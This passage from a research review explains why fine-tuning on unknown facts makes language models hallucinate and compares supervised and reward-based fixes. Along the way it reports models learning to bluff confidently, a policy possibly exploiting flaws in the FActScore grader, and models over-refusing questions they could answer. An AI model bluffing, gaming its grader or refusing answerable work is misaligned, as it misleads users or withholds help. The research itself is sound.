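In the formula, learning about 61 unknown facts, or 1 percent of the training set, lowers accuracy by only 0.083 points, which is about nine of the 10,481 test questions. K and U both rise as training goes on, so the formula can't establish that learning those facts causes the errors. The deletion test is better evidence that it does.

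Fine-tuning on unknown facts, such as where obscure places are, also made the model somewhat worse at kinds of question that the training data did not include, such as who founded a company. Seven relations had been set aside to test this. The formula for these questions was 36.2 + 3.2 · K − 3.0 · U, and the largest loss was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the relations in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to produce answers that its knowledge doesn't support, which is Schulman's explanation.

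### Why the result is not evidence of bluffing

Every demonstration in this experiment gave an answer, and the models answered every test question, so an 11.7-point drop in accuracy was also an 11.7-point rise in wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues could therefore use accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, which they defined as a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question whose answer the base model knew. They acknowledged that the model might have lost the fact or might still hold it and give another answer, but they did not try to separate the two cases.

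Schulman's claim is mainly about questions whose answers the model never knew, and all the versions guessed on those. At early stopping, the model trained only on HighlyKnown facts and the model trained only on Unknown facts were both wrong on 99.4 percent of the Unknown test questions. Even when the training data perfectly matched what the model knew, the model still guessed whenever it didn't know an answer, because it had never seen an abstention. The experiment shows that learning new facts damages a model's use of old ones. Detecting a difference in willingness to guess would have required letting the models abstain or measuring their confidence. Gekhman and colleagues did run one version with "I don't know" as the answer to the Unknown examples, but that version tests a remedy rather than claim 1.

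Gekhman and colleagues also used only one model, because grading and the long training runs took a lot of computation. Others have since found the same kind of damage in several open models.

### Interference between similar names

Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked what causes the damage in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They worked mostly with Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and confirmed the main results on two models with 7 and 8 billion. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested on other HighlyKnown facts. Test accuracy peaked at 93 percent in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

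Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. The behavioral explanation, which they attribute to Schulman among others, is that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows, so any unknown facts should do similar damage. The second is that capacity is limited and new facts push out old ones, so the damage should depend on the number of new facts. The third is interference, in which new facts distort old ones that the network represents similarly, so only new facts about similar things should do much harm.

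To tell these apart, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After a million new facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points when the invented names looked real and by about 4 points when they were codes.

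In a second test with 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of code. They measured how similar the base model's representations of each kind of name were to its representations of real city names, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction.

| Kind of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
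|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain the pattern, they treat the network as a memory that stores each fact as a pair of vectors, a key for the subject and an output direction for the answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of a possible answer y to an old question by about

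η · ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way, and η is the learning rate. The vectors u_y and u_new are the output directions of y and of the new answer, ū is the average output direction under the model's current predictions, and k_new and k_old are the keys of the two subjects. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. After enough such steps, the model may place Milan in Greece. Learning a code produces an equally large update, but its key overlaps much less with Milan's, so the scores for Milan change much less.

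The theory predicts which facts do more damage, but not how much damage they do. In the full version, forgetting depends on the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old one. Using the similarities in the table as the overlaps gives about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000, for a million codes and about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000, for 10,000 realistic names. The codes should therefore do far more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the realistic names. The relevant overlap for codes must be much smaller than their raw similarity. Kaplan and colleagues themselves call the account qualitative.

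### Self-distillation

If new facts do harm by shifting the model's answers to old questions, a penalty on such shifts should help. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. Then they trained on the full mixture with the loss

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. L_distill measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ, which they set to 1, weights that penalty. This method is called self-distillation because the model learns partly from an earlier version of itself.

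The loss of accuracy on old facts shrank from about 15 points to about 2. The model still learned 93.4 percent of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that penalize changes to the network's weights rather than its output recovered at most about 5 points. The penalty on output changes is closely related to the β term in the InstructGPT objective. Gao objected to that term's resistance to change, but here the same resistance protects what the model already knows.

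Kaplan and colleagues also tried self-distillation on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca data, where facts are scattered through ordinary instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below the highest value in any of their runs after ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.7 points below it after self-distillation. But ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points from its starting value, or about six of the 229 test questions. Realistic instruction data therefore did little damage in this test, and much less than in the experiments where half of the data were unknown facts.

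### Where in the network the damage occurs

Two other groups looked inside the network for the damage done by fine-tuning on unknown facts, and they disagree about where it is. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people with birth years, death years, majors and universities. They taught a Qwen model about 2,000 of them by continued pretraining and left the rest unknown to it. When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute, such as majors, were about unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Even a few unknown examples did severe damage if the training data had no known examples of the same attribute.

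The tokens of the person's name also had less attention weight when the model produced the answer. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that held the attention layers' outputs near their original values, the damage shrank for the affected attribute and for real questions from Wikidata. They also found that if the last 20 percent of the training examples were known facts, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known facts in at random helped less.

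Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on biographies of new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones, while attention patterns barely changed. They reproduced the main effects in a tiny network without attention layers, and concluded that new facts corrupt the feed-forward layers, which store associations between names and attributes.

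One experiment by Kaplan and colleagues supports this second view. When they updated only the feed-forward layers, the damage was the same as when they updated the whole network. When they updated only the attention layers, there was almost no damage, but the model learned only about 1 percent of the new facts. Attention to a name can shift even when the attention layers are frozen, because their inputs change, so the drop that Dang and colleagues measured could be an effect of damage elsewhere in the network. The two groups also used different models and training data, and no one has run both analyses on the same model.

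The two groups that studied how the damage spreads agree better, since both found that a superficial likeness to the new material was enough to cause errors. In a test with reworded reasoning tasks, Dang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by 16.6 percent on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 percent on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Kaplan and colleagues found that the errors depended on the resemblance between names.

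### Does interference replace Schulman's explanation?

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the errors come from interference rather than behavior cloning. The evidence is good for the errors they measured. A general habit of answering doesn't explain why a million codes do less harm than 10,000 realistic names. It also poorly explains why a model would get a question wrong that it used to get right, since in Schulman's picture the fact is still in the graph and the model has learned to look it up. The accuracy loss in the PaLM experiment probably comes mostly from interference too, although no one has repeated the test with invented names on that model.

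But the base model could reliably answer all of their main test questions, and none of the models had learned to abstain. A model can hallucinate because it has forgotten a fact, such as that Milan is in Italy, or because it never learned the fact, as when it makes up a country for an unfamiliar town. Schulman was mainly concerned with the second case. Interference, rather than his explanation, accounts for the loss of old knowledge, but claim 1 remains untested.

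Even with a better test, the invented-names experiment might not distinguish a learned habit of guessing from interference. Kaplan and colleagues assume that such a habit would spread equally from any unknown fact. But a network could learn to guess about things that look like real places and treat codes as a special case, in which case guessing would spread by resemblance, as interference would. Self-distillation can't separate the two explanations either, because the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy would suppress both. It also wouldn't teach the model to abstain, since the frozen copy had only practiced answering.

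Zucchet and colleagues come closer to measuring bluffing, because they looked at confidence. A model that knows nothing about a person should give each university a probability based on how common it is. Their models instead gave confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data. This began as soon as the models learned facts about the people in the training data, before any fine-tuning. So fine-tuning on unknown facts can't be the only source of bluffing, which fits the result of Kalai and colleagues about base models. However, the models were less confident about unseen people than about familiar ones, which is the kind of signal Schulman's remedy needs.

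### Training on a larger model's answers

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested Schulman's prediction about small models that learn from a larger model's answers. They put questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, to two base versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They built a training set from each model's answers, keeping the correct ones and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7B model on either its own set or the 13B model's set and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

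The 7B model gave more wrong answers after training on the 13B model's data at each of the five training lengths tested. The increases ranged from 44 to 234 percent and averaged 125 percent.

| 7B model trained on data from | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong over all questions | Wrong over attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 | 4.0% | 9.1% |
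| The 13B model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 | 8.5% | 16.0% |

Training on the larger model's data made the small model answer about 1,570 more questions, and it got half of them right. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, both versions would score about 6,340 points. The version trained on its own data would score higher only if the penalty were larger. Hallucinations increased, as predicted, but the model also gave more correct answers.

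This result is more direct evidence for claim 1 than the accuracy losses are, since the model could say "I don't know" and said it less often. The cause is less certain. The 13B model got more questions right, so its data contained fewer examples of "I don't know". Training on answers it didn't know may have taught the 7B model to guess, as Schulman thought, or the model may have copied the higher rate of answering in the data. Wee and Baghdadi themselves point to the smaller number of "I don't know" examples, but they didn't run a control with equal numbers in both sets. They also tested only one pair of models, and some of the reference answers in TriviaQA are wrong or incomplete.

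Gekhman and colleagues cite a related result by Lin and colleagues (2024) that doesn't involve a larger model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one model on text that a pretrained model had written from memory, and another on text it had written with the help of retrieved documents. The second model was less factual, even though its training text drew on better information. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to new facts in the documents. If they are right, developers can't avoid the problem just by making the demonstrations more accurate.

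## Supervised and reinforcement training under the same controls: the experiment of Kang and colleagues

The experiments on unknown facts described so far used only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning on such facts has different effects. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the same base model, Meta's Llama 2 7B, with both methods. Within each method, they changed only how the training handled questions that the base model tended to get wrong. The questions came from TriviaQA and from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on academic subjects.

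### The blind guess

Fine-tuning lowers the average loss over all the training examples. On a familiar question, the pretrained model already associates the question with its answer, and a small adjustment brings the answer out. On an unfamiliar question there is little to bring out, and memorizing the answer is slow, as Gekhman and colleagues also found. But the model can still lower its loss on the unfamiliar questions as a group by learning what sort of answer tends to go with them. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

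P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σ_i L(P(y), s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples. Here s_i is the supervision for example i (a target answer or a reward function), L is the training loss, and argmin picks the distribution of answers with the lowest total loss. The question doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so this distribution is the same for every unfamiliar question. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model learns it during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

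In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an example is −log P(s_i), and the total is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency. Suppose 50 of 100 unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the target B and 50 have the target C. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving B and C a probability of one half each, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per question. Giving all four letters equal probability would raise the loss to log 4, or about 1.39. If all 100 questions had the target "I don't know", the model could bring its loss close to zero by giving that reply a probability close to one. In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is the reply with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar questions.

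The idea extends earlier work on neural networks in general. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, a network's outputs drifted towards the single answer that minimizes the average training loss. This happened on eight datasets of images and text, but not on inputs designed to fool the network. In that study the fallback answer reflected the whole training set, whereas the newer hypothesis is that in a fine-tuned language model it reflects only the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning data.

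The blind guess is an extreme case of Gao's formula for an imitator, in which the question contains no clue about what the demonstrator knew. Real questions usually contain some clue. A fine-tuned model asked for a year, for example, will guess a year. The formula is therefore exact only on a test like MMLU, where every question has the same four possible answers. Elsewhere, it is better read as a claim about the type of reply.

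### Three ways to label the same questions

To decide which TriviaQA questions were unfamiliar, Kang and colleagues showed the base model a few solved examples and sampled 12 answers to each question. A training question counted as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. This is much looser than the Unknown grade that Gekhman and colleagues used, since the base model could get an "unfamiliar" question right up to five times out of 12. On MMLU, a question counted as unfamiliar if the probability of the correct letter was below about 70 percent.

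The MMLU experiment tested whether the unfamiliar examples in a model's training set determine how it guesses. In one training set, the four answer letters were equally common on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. In the other, they were equally common on familiar questions, but half the targets on unfamiliar questions were B and half were C. The models trained on these two sets both usually picked the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became more unfamiliar, the first model's predictions approached 25 percent for each letter. The second model's predictions approached 50 percent B and 50 percent C, even when the right answer was A or D.

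This result is closer to claim 1 than the accuracy losses in the PaLM experiment, because the models carried a habit over from unknown training questions to unknown test questions. There was no reason to expect the base model to favor B and C. But the models couldn't abstain, so the result shows what determines the form of a guess, but not why a model guesses instead of abstaining.

On TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues used three sets of labels.

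| Labels in the training data | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| True answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions, true answers on the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" on the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mixture that did not change with familiarity |

The random labels are an important control because they show that the placement of "I don't know" replies matters even when their number is fixed. Two of the training sets contained equal numbers of these replies, but only the model that had seen them on unfamiliar questions learned to abstain selectively. Wee and Baghdadi had no such control. Kang and colleagues didn't use a larger model's answers, so their experiment doesn't settle that case.

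Random labels are also roughly what a contractor would produce who thought that a model should sometimes admit ignorance but didn't know which questions it could answer. Claim 2 concerns that contractor. The model trained on random labels learned only how common admissions of ignorance were, as the training loss predicts. The matched labels worked because Kang and colleagues had sampled from the base model to find which questions should get them.

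Selective abstention on new questions also supports Schulman's belief that models have a usable signal of what they know. Training on "I don't know" labels can't give a model the answer to a test question it has never seen, so whether it abstains must depend on something in the question or in its own response to it. Some of that signal could be superficial, since questions about obscure people, for example, may look obscure.

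All three training sets contained unfamiliar questions, so the experiment did not test training only on what the model knows. In that case, the sum that defines the blind guess would be empty and the hypothesis would make no prediction. Gekhman and colleagues tried something close to this with their HighlyKnown training set, and the model still guessed on almost every Unknown question. Removing unfamiliar examples therefore protects what the model already knows but does not teach it to abstain. To teach abstention by imitation, developers have to keep those examples and change their answers.

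### Two rewards that differ by one number

For reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues used PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. They gave the MMLU questions a fifth option, E, for abstaining, and on TriviaQA the model could write "I don't know". A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining scored −3 in one version of the reward and 0 in the other.

A model that knows nothing about a four-option question has one chance in four of being right, so its average reward for guessing is

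(1/4) · 2 + (3/4) · (−3) = 0.5 − 2.25 = −1.75

Guessing is better than abstaining by 1.25 points when abstaining scores −3, but worse by 1.75 points when abstaining scores 0. The rewards for right and wrong answers are the same in both versions, and so is the model's chance of guessing correctly.

If abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 60 percent, by the general threshold formula. If abstaining scores −3, answering is always at least as good, because no answer can score lower.

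| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering | Best choice if abstaining scores −3 | Best choice if abstaining scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.95 | Answer | Abstain |
| 25% | −1.75 | Answer | Abstain |
| 50% | −0.50 | Answer | Abstain |
| 90% | 1.50 | Answer | Answer |

The trained models behaved as this arithmetic implies. On familiar questions they mostly gave the right answer under either reward. As questions became less familiar, models penalized 3 points for abstaining guessed more, while those with no such penalty abstained more. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Kang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiments on Mistral 7B, another open model, and found the same pattern after both supervised and reinforcement training.

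The table also shows how weak the incentive to guess can be. On an open-ended trivia question where the model has a 1 percent chance of being right, guessing beats abstaining by only 0.05 points when wrong answers and abstentions both score −3. The TriviaQA model still drifted towards guessing. A model can learn to guess from a reward that favors guessing only slightly, as long as nothing in the reward discourages it. A later test on school math problems supports using average rewards as a guide. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found that when answering had a higher average reward than the guaranteed reward for "I don't know", no run ended with the model abstaining on nearly everything.

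Before the reinforcement stage, Kang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make the model choose E on half of the MMLU questions and write "I don't know" on 40 percent of the TriviaQA questions. Goldberg had recommended this order. The reward with −3 for abstaining therefore undid a behavior the model had already learned. This suggests that developers who teach "I don't know" by example and then switch to a pass-or-fail reward could lose that behavior too.

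The starting model also makes it harder to attribute the good result entirely to reinforcement learning. The paper's appendix reports what share of that model's training examples were abstentions, but not which questions they were paired with. If they were paired with the unfamiliar questions, the model had already partly learned which questions to abstain on during supervised training. If they were assigned at random, it learned this entirely from the reward.

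### What remains of the difference between the methods

Supervised and reinforcement training each produced both a model that guessed and a model that abstained, depending on how training treated unfamiliar questions. This result contradicts the broad form of the OpenAI argument, that imitation causes hallucination and reinforcement learning cures it. It is consistent with a narrower form, that demonstrations written without regard to the model's knowledge teach it to guess, and a reward that scores abstaining above a wrong answer teaches it to abstain.

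Supervised training still takes more work from the developer, who has to sample the model's answers to every training question, choose a cutoff and rewrite the targets, and repeat this for each new model. Reinforcement learning needs only a reference answer for each question and one scoring rule for all questions and models. The model learns the limits of its knowledge by trying answers and receiving scores. For a company that trains many models, this difference in work may matter more than any difference in principle.

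The two methods also use different cutoffs for when a model should answer. Relabeling on TriviaQA sets the cutoff at six right answers out of 12, or 50 percent, and treats a question just below it the same as one the model never gets right. The reward sets the cutoff at 60 percent and penalizes a model less for ignoring it when the chance of being right is close to 60 percent. Kang and colleagues plotted replies by familiarity but gave no overall error or over-refusal rates for the short-answer models, so their experiment can't show which method more accurately separates questions the model should answer from those it should decline.

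Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, compared supervised and preference training on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using questions from TriviaQA. They found that supervised training on "I don't know" labels matched to what the model knew made it decline some questions it could answer, and that preference training, such as DPO, reduced the problem. They counted a question as known only if all ten sampled answers were right, and a stricter cutoff makes over-refusal more likely.

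### Reward models hallucinate too

Long answers are harder for both methods. A developer can't replace a whole biography with "I don't know" just because the model is unsure about the person's birthplace. The ideal training target would include only the details that this particular model knows, and writing thousands of these targets is expensive. Reinforcement learning doesn't require written targets, but it needs a score for every response the model produces, and fact-checking is slow.

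Kang and colleagues used FActScore, an automatic pipeline that splits a response into single claims and checks each one against retrieved text. Their reward added 2 points for each true claim and subtracted 3 for each false one. An omitted claim scores zero, so the model should include a claim only if it is more than 60 percent likely to be true. In the first version of the paper, they noted that a reward that counted only true claims would not discourage guessing, because false claims would not lower the score.

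FActScore was too slow to score every response during training, so Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict its results. A reward model can lack the same knowledge as the model it scores. Their example is the false sentence "Yinghui Yu is an American mathematician". A reward model that never saw the name in training has no information to check the sentence against and may give it a high score.

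Kang and colleagues trained reward models to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the familiar training examples were correct, while the unfamiliar ones were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the model. As the blind-guess hypothesis predicts, the models' outputs on unfamiliar test questions drifted towards 1 if their unfamiliar training examples had been correct and towards 0 if they had been wrong, whether or not the answer being scored was correct.

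If the reward model scores a false claim as true, the claim earns +2 where leaving it out would earn 0, so training makes the policy (the model being trained) write more claims like it. If the reward model scores a true claim as false, the claim earns −3 and the policy learns to leave out claims like it. The reader then loses a fact but isn't misled. Low scores for unfamiliar claims will also usually be right, since most of what a model says about subjects it doesn't know is false.

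This is the careless rater problem from the discussion of claim 4, with a reward model as the rater. By the same arithmetic, the policy gets more reward by leaving out false claims only if the reward model catches more than 40 percent of them. A reward model might easily catch that many about famous people but not about obscure ones, where the policy makes most of its errors.

### Building a conservative reward model

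Developers often train a reward model on data collected without regard to the model they are training. To reproduce this practice, Kang and colleagues trained what they call a standard reward model on GPT-3.5 responses labeled with FActScore. GPT-3.5 gets some things right that Llama 2 7B has never learned, so a reward model built on Llama 2 7B learns from those examples that unfamiliar claims often deserve high scores. Schulman had predicted that a small model would learn to make things up by imitating a larger one. Here, a similar mismatch teaches a reward model to approve claims it can't verify.

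Their alternative, the conservative reward model, takes four steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the task with supervised training.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write responses to a set of prompts.
3. Label those responses with FActScore.
4. Train the reward model, starting from the same base model, on the labeled responses.

This works because the model that writes the responses and the reward model that scores them share a base, so they lack the same knowledge. Where that knowledge is missing, the first model mostly makes things up, and its responses get low labels. Unfamiliar claims in the reward model's training data therefore mostly come with low scores, and it learns to give a low score when it can't determine whether a claim is true. Each reward model needed 10,000 labeled responses per task, far fewer than reinforcement learning would have needed if FActScore had scored every response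 directly.

On new responses from the supervised model, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the true reward when the subject was unfamiliar, but the conservative reward model did not.

### Biographies and plot summaries

Kang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and to summarize the premises of films and books. The supervised model learned from the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles. The two reinforcement learning runs started from that supervised model, used the same prompts, and differed only in their reward models. The researchers tested the models on about 5,000 new prompts for each task.

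| Share of claims that were true | Supervised only | Supervised, then RL with standard reward model | Supervised, then RL with conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

Reinforcement learning with the standard reward model cut the share of false claims in biographies from 53 to 47 percent, and the conservative reward model cut it to 36. On plot summaries, the share fell from 55 percent to 46 with the standard model and 20 with the conservative one. So most of the gain came from the choice of data for the reward model, and a smaller part came from adding reinforcement learning. Small gaps in these results deserve some caution, because in the first version of the paper Kang and colleagues reported 59 percent for the standard model and 50 for the conservative one on biographies, although the order was the same.

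The model trained with the conservative reward model produced at least as many true claims as the supervised model at every level of familiarity, and far fewer false ones, so its higher share of true claims didn't come only from saying very little. It became vaguer on unfamiliar subjects, though. When Kang and colleagues asked for the premise of *The Whales of August*, the supervised model named a fictional Maine town and two sisters, with the actresses who played them. The other model wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. For *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog and his owner Jimmy, while the other model described a series of short films with puppets, which is nearly right.

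Others have found that models can become too vague. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained against hallucination learned to avoid errors by putting less information in their answers, and that the researchers had to add countermeasures. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper from Baidu, Li, Wang and colleagues found that rewards based on FActScore alone consistently increased accuracy but reduced coverage.

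Li and colleagues kept the central idea of the conservative reward model, and trained theirs on claims that the base model had made and a fact-checking model had verified. They added a checklist of true facts that the base model had produced across eight sampled responses to each prompt. The policy earned points for covering the checklist, so it scored lower when it omitted facts the model knew. They also got better results when they ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. They attribute this to models losing knowledge in supervised training, which would fit the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

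Another problem is that FActScore both labeled the training data for the reward models and graded the final test, so the policy could have gained by exploiting flaws in FActScore. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found one such flaw in FActScore and two similar tools, which give credit for supported claims even if they have nothing to do with the prompt. Removing irrelevant claims lowered measured accuracy by 4 to 15 points for the methods that wrote long answers. The examples that Kang and colleagues printed stay on topic, but they are too few to rule out that the policy exploited this flaw.

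Amatya and colleagues also tried to reproduce five other methods of training for factual accuracy. None reproduced in full, and when they applied all five to a newer Llama model that Meta had already trained as an assistant, almost none improved significantly on it. They didn't test conservative reward models, and their starting point was much stronger than a base model with one round of supervised training, so their result doesn't refute Kang and colleagues. It does suggest that a jump from 45 to 80 percent should be expected mainly on a narrow task from a weak starting point. They also found that the design of the reward mattered more than the choice between reinforcement learning and training on fixed examples, which agrees with the short-answer experiments on TriviaQA and MMLU.

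The supervised baseline was also weak because, for biographies and plots, Kang and colleagues trained it only on true answers from Wikipedia, which are full of details that Llama 2 7B doesn't know. On TriviaQA, they had also trained supervised models on answers matched to what the models knew, and had found that training on the true answers caused guessing. They skipped the matched version for biographies and plots because its targets would be hard to collect. That is a fair reason to prefer reinforcement learning in practice, but the table doesn't show how much of the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training better demonstrations would have closed.

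## Supervised fine-tuning matched to what the model knows

Claim 2 is that demonstrators can't put "I don't know" in the right places because they don't know what the model knows. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem on trivia questions by sampling the base model's answers before writing the labels, but they thought this would be too hard for long answers. Other researchers have turned the step into a general method, and one group has applied it to long answers for about a cent per answer.

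### Probing the model before writing the labels

The developer samples the pretrained model's replies to each training question and sets a cutoff, such as half of the replies being correct. Examples above the cutoff stay unchanged. The developer can delete an example below it, replace its answer with "I don't know", or rewrite a long answer to leave out the facts the model lacks. Deletion alone doesn't teach a model to abstain, as Gekhman and colleagues showed with their HighlyKnown training set.

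Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this approach in *R-Tuning*. They asked a base model each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The stated confidence matches the model's knowledge, but the training answers still contain facts the model doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning such facts makes a model hallucinate more, though Zhang and colleagues probably limited this effect by training for only one pass through the data.

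A variant of R-Tuning sorts the questions by how much the model's replies vary, without checking whether they are right. It has the model answer each question ten times and marks the half of the questions with the most varied replies as unsure. It measures this variation by the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of replies that gave a particular answer. The entropy is 0 if all ten replies are the same and ln 10, or about 2.3, if all ten are different. In 8 of 12 comparisons, this variant was better than the original at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

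Meta used this method for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its developers wanted the later stages of training to make the model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. They took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one, and sampled its answers. Llama 3 then graded the answers against the passage and rated how informative they were. If the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as training data. Contractors therefore didn't have to guess what the model knew. But the questions cover only facts in the pretraining data, so they can identify facts the model failed to retain but not facts it never saw.

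### Rewriting long answers one statement at a time

A long answer usually mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, therefore split each training answer into single statements and ask which of them the base model knows. They call an example knowledge-aligned if

C(R* | P) ⊆ K(M_base)

Here P is the prompt, R* is the training answer, C is the set of statements that the model has to supply from memory, and K(M_base) is everything the base model knows. C excludes facts given in the prompt but includes unstated knowledge, such as the form of a haiku when the prompt asks for one. No one can observe K(M_base) directly, so every method has to approximate it.

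Becker and colleagues compared two existing methods, FLAME and UNIT-cut, with two of their own.

| Method | Where the training answer comes from | Which statements count as known |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The base model | All of them |
| UNIT-cut | The original data | Those to which the base model gives a high enough probability |
| Evidence Rewrite | The base model, prompted to write at length | Those that Wikipedia supports |
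| Recall Rewrite | The original data | Those the base model can recall when questioned |

In Recall Rewrite, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini writes five questions about each statement in an answer, and the base model answers each question twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each reply supports the statement, contradicts it or is unrelated. A statement counts as known if at least two questions got a supporting reply and at most two got a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer without the unknown statements, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

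One original answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's replies gave 27 percent, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite deleted the correct 85 percent figure because it checks claims against the model's knowledge.

The training data were 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers and other contributors. With Qwen 3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, Recall Rewrite kept 79 percent of the statements that depended on knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each version of the data with the same settings. They then asked the fine-tuned models for 500 biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, and for descriptions of 500 people, places and things from the WildHalu test, about half of which have no Wikipedia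 page. An automatic pipeline checked the facts.

| Training data | WildHalu: supported statements | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported statements | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: number of supported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 4 | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 6 | 5,066 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 0 | 45.1% | 3 | 5,043 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 1 | 42.3% | 6 | 3,663 |
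| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 252 | 2,561 |

FLAME didn't help, probably because a base model's own answers contain false statements and FLAME trains on them unchecked. UNIT-cut raised the share of supported statements in biographies by nine percentage points and lost almost no true ones. Recall Rewrite raised it by 20 points, but the model declined to write half of the biographies and produced half as many true statements.

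Becker and colleagues also report that Recall Rewrite raised FActScore on biographies from 34.1 to 76.4. FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported, so the 252 refusals alone account for about 50 of the 76 points, and a model that refused everything would score 100. A fairer comparison uses the 248 people whom both models wrote about. For these people, the average answer went from 14.7 true and 15.6 false statements to 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The true share rose from about 49 to 56 percent, so more than half of the 20-point gain came from refusing to write about the harder subjects.

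The Recall Rewrite model mostly refused to write about people whom the ordinary model, trained on the original answers, got wrong. The ordinary model wrote biographies of 248 of the 252 people whom the Recall Rewrite model declined. In 224 of those biographies, fewer than 40 percent of the statements were true, and in only one were at least 70 percent true. On WildHalu, the refusals matched the ordinary model's errors less closely. Of the 55 subjects refused, the ordinary model got 31 mostly wrong and 8 mostly right. For example, the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe Lovenox, a blood thinner, although all 21 of the ordinary model's statements about it were true.

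### The same number of refusals, with different answers around them

Becker and colleagues then varied only the share of known statements in the training answers. Each version of the training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

| Known share of the statements that depend on knowledge | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
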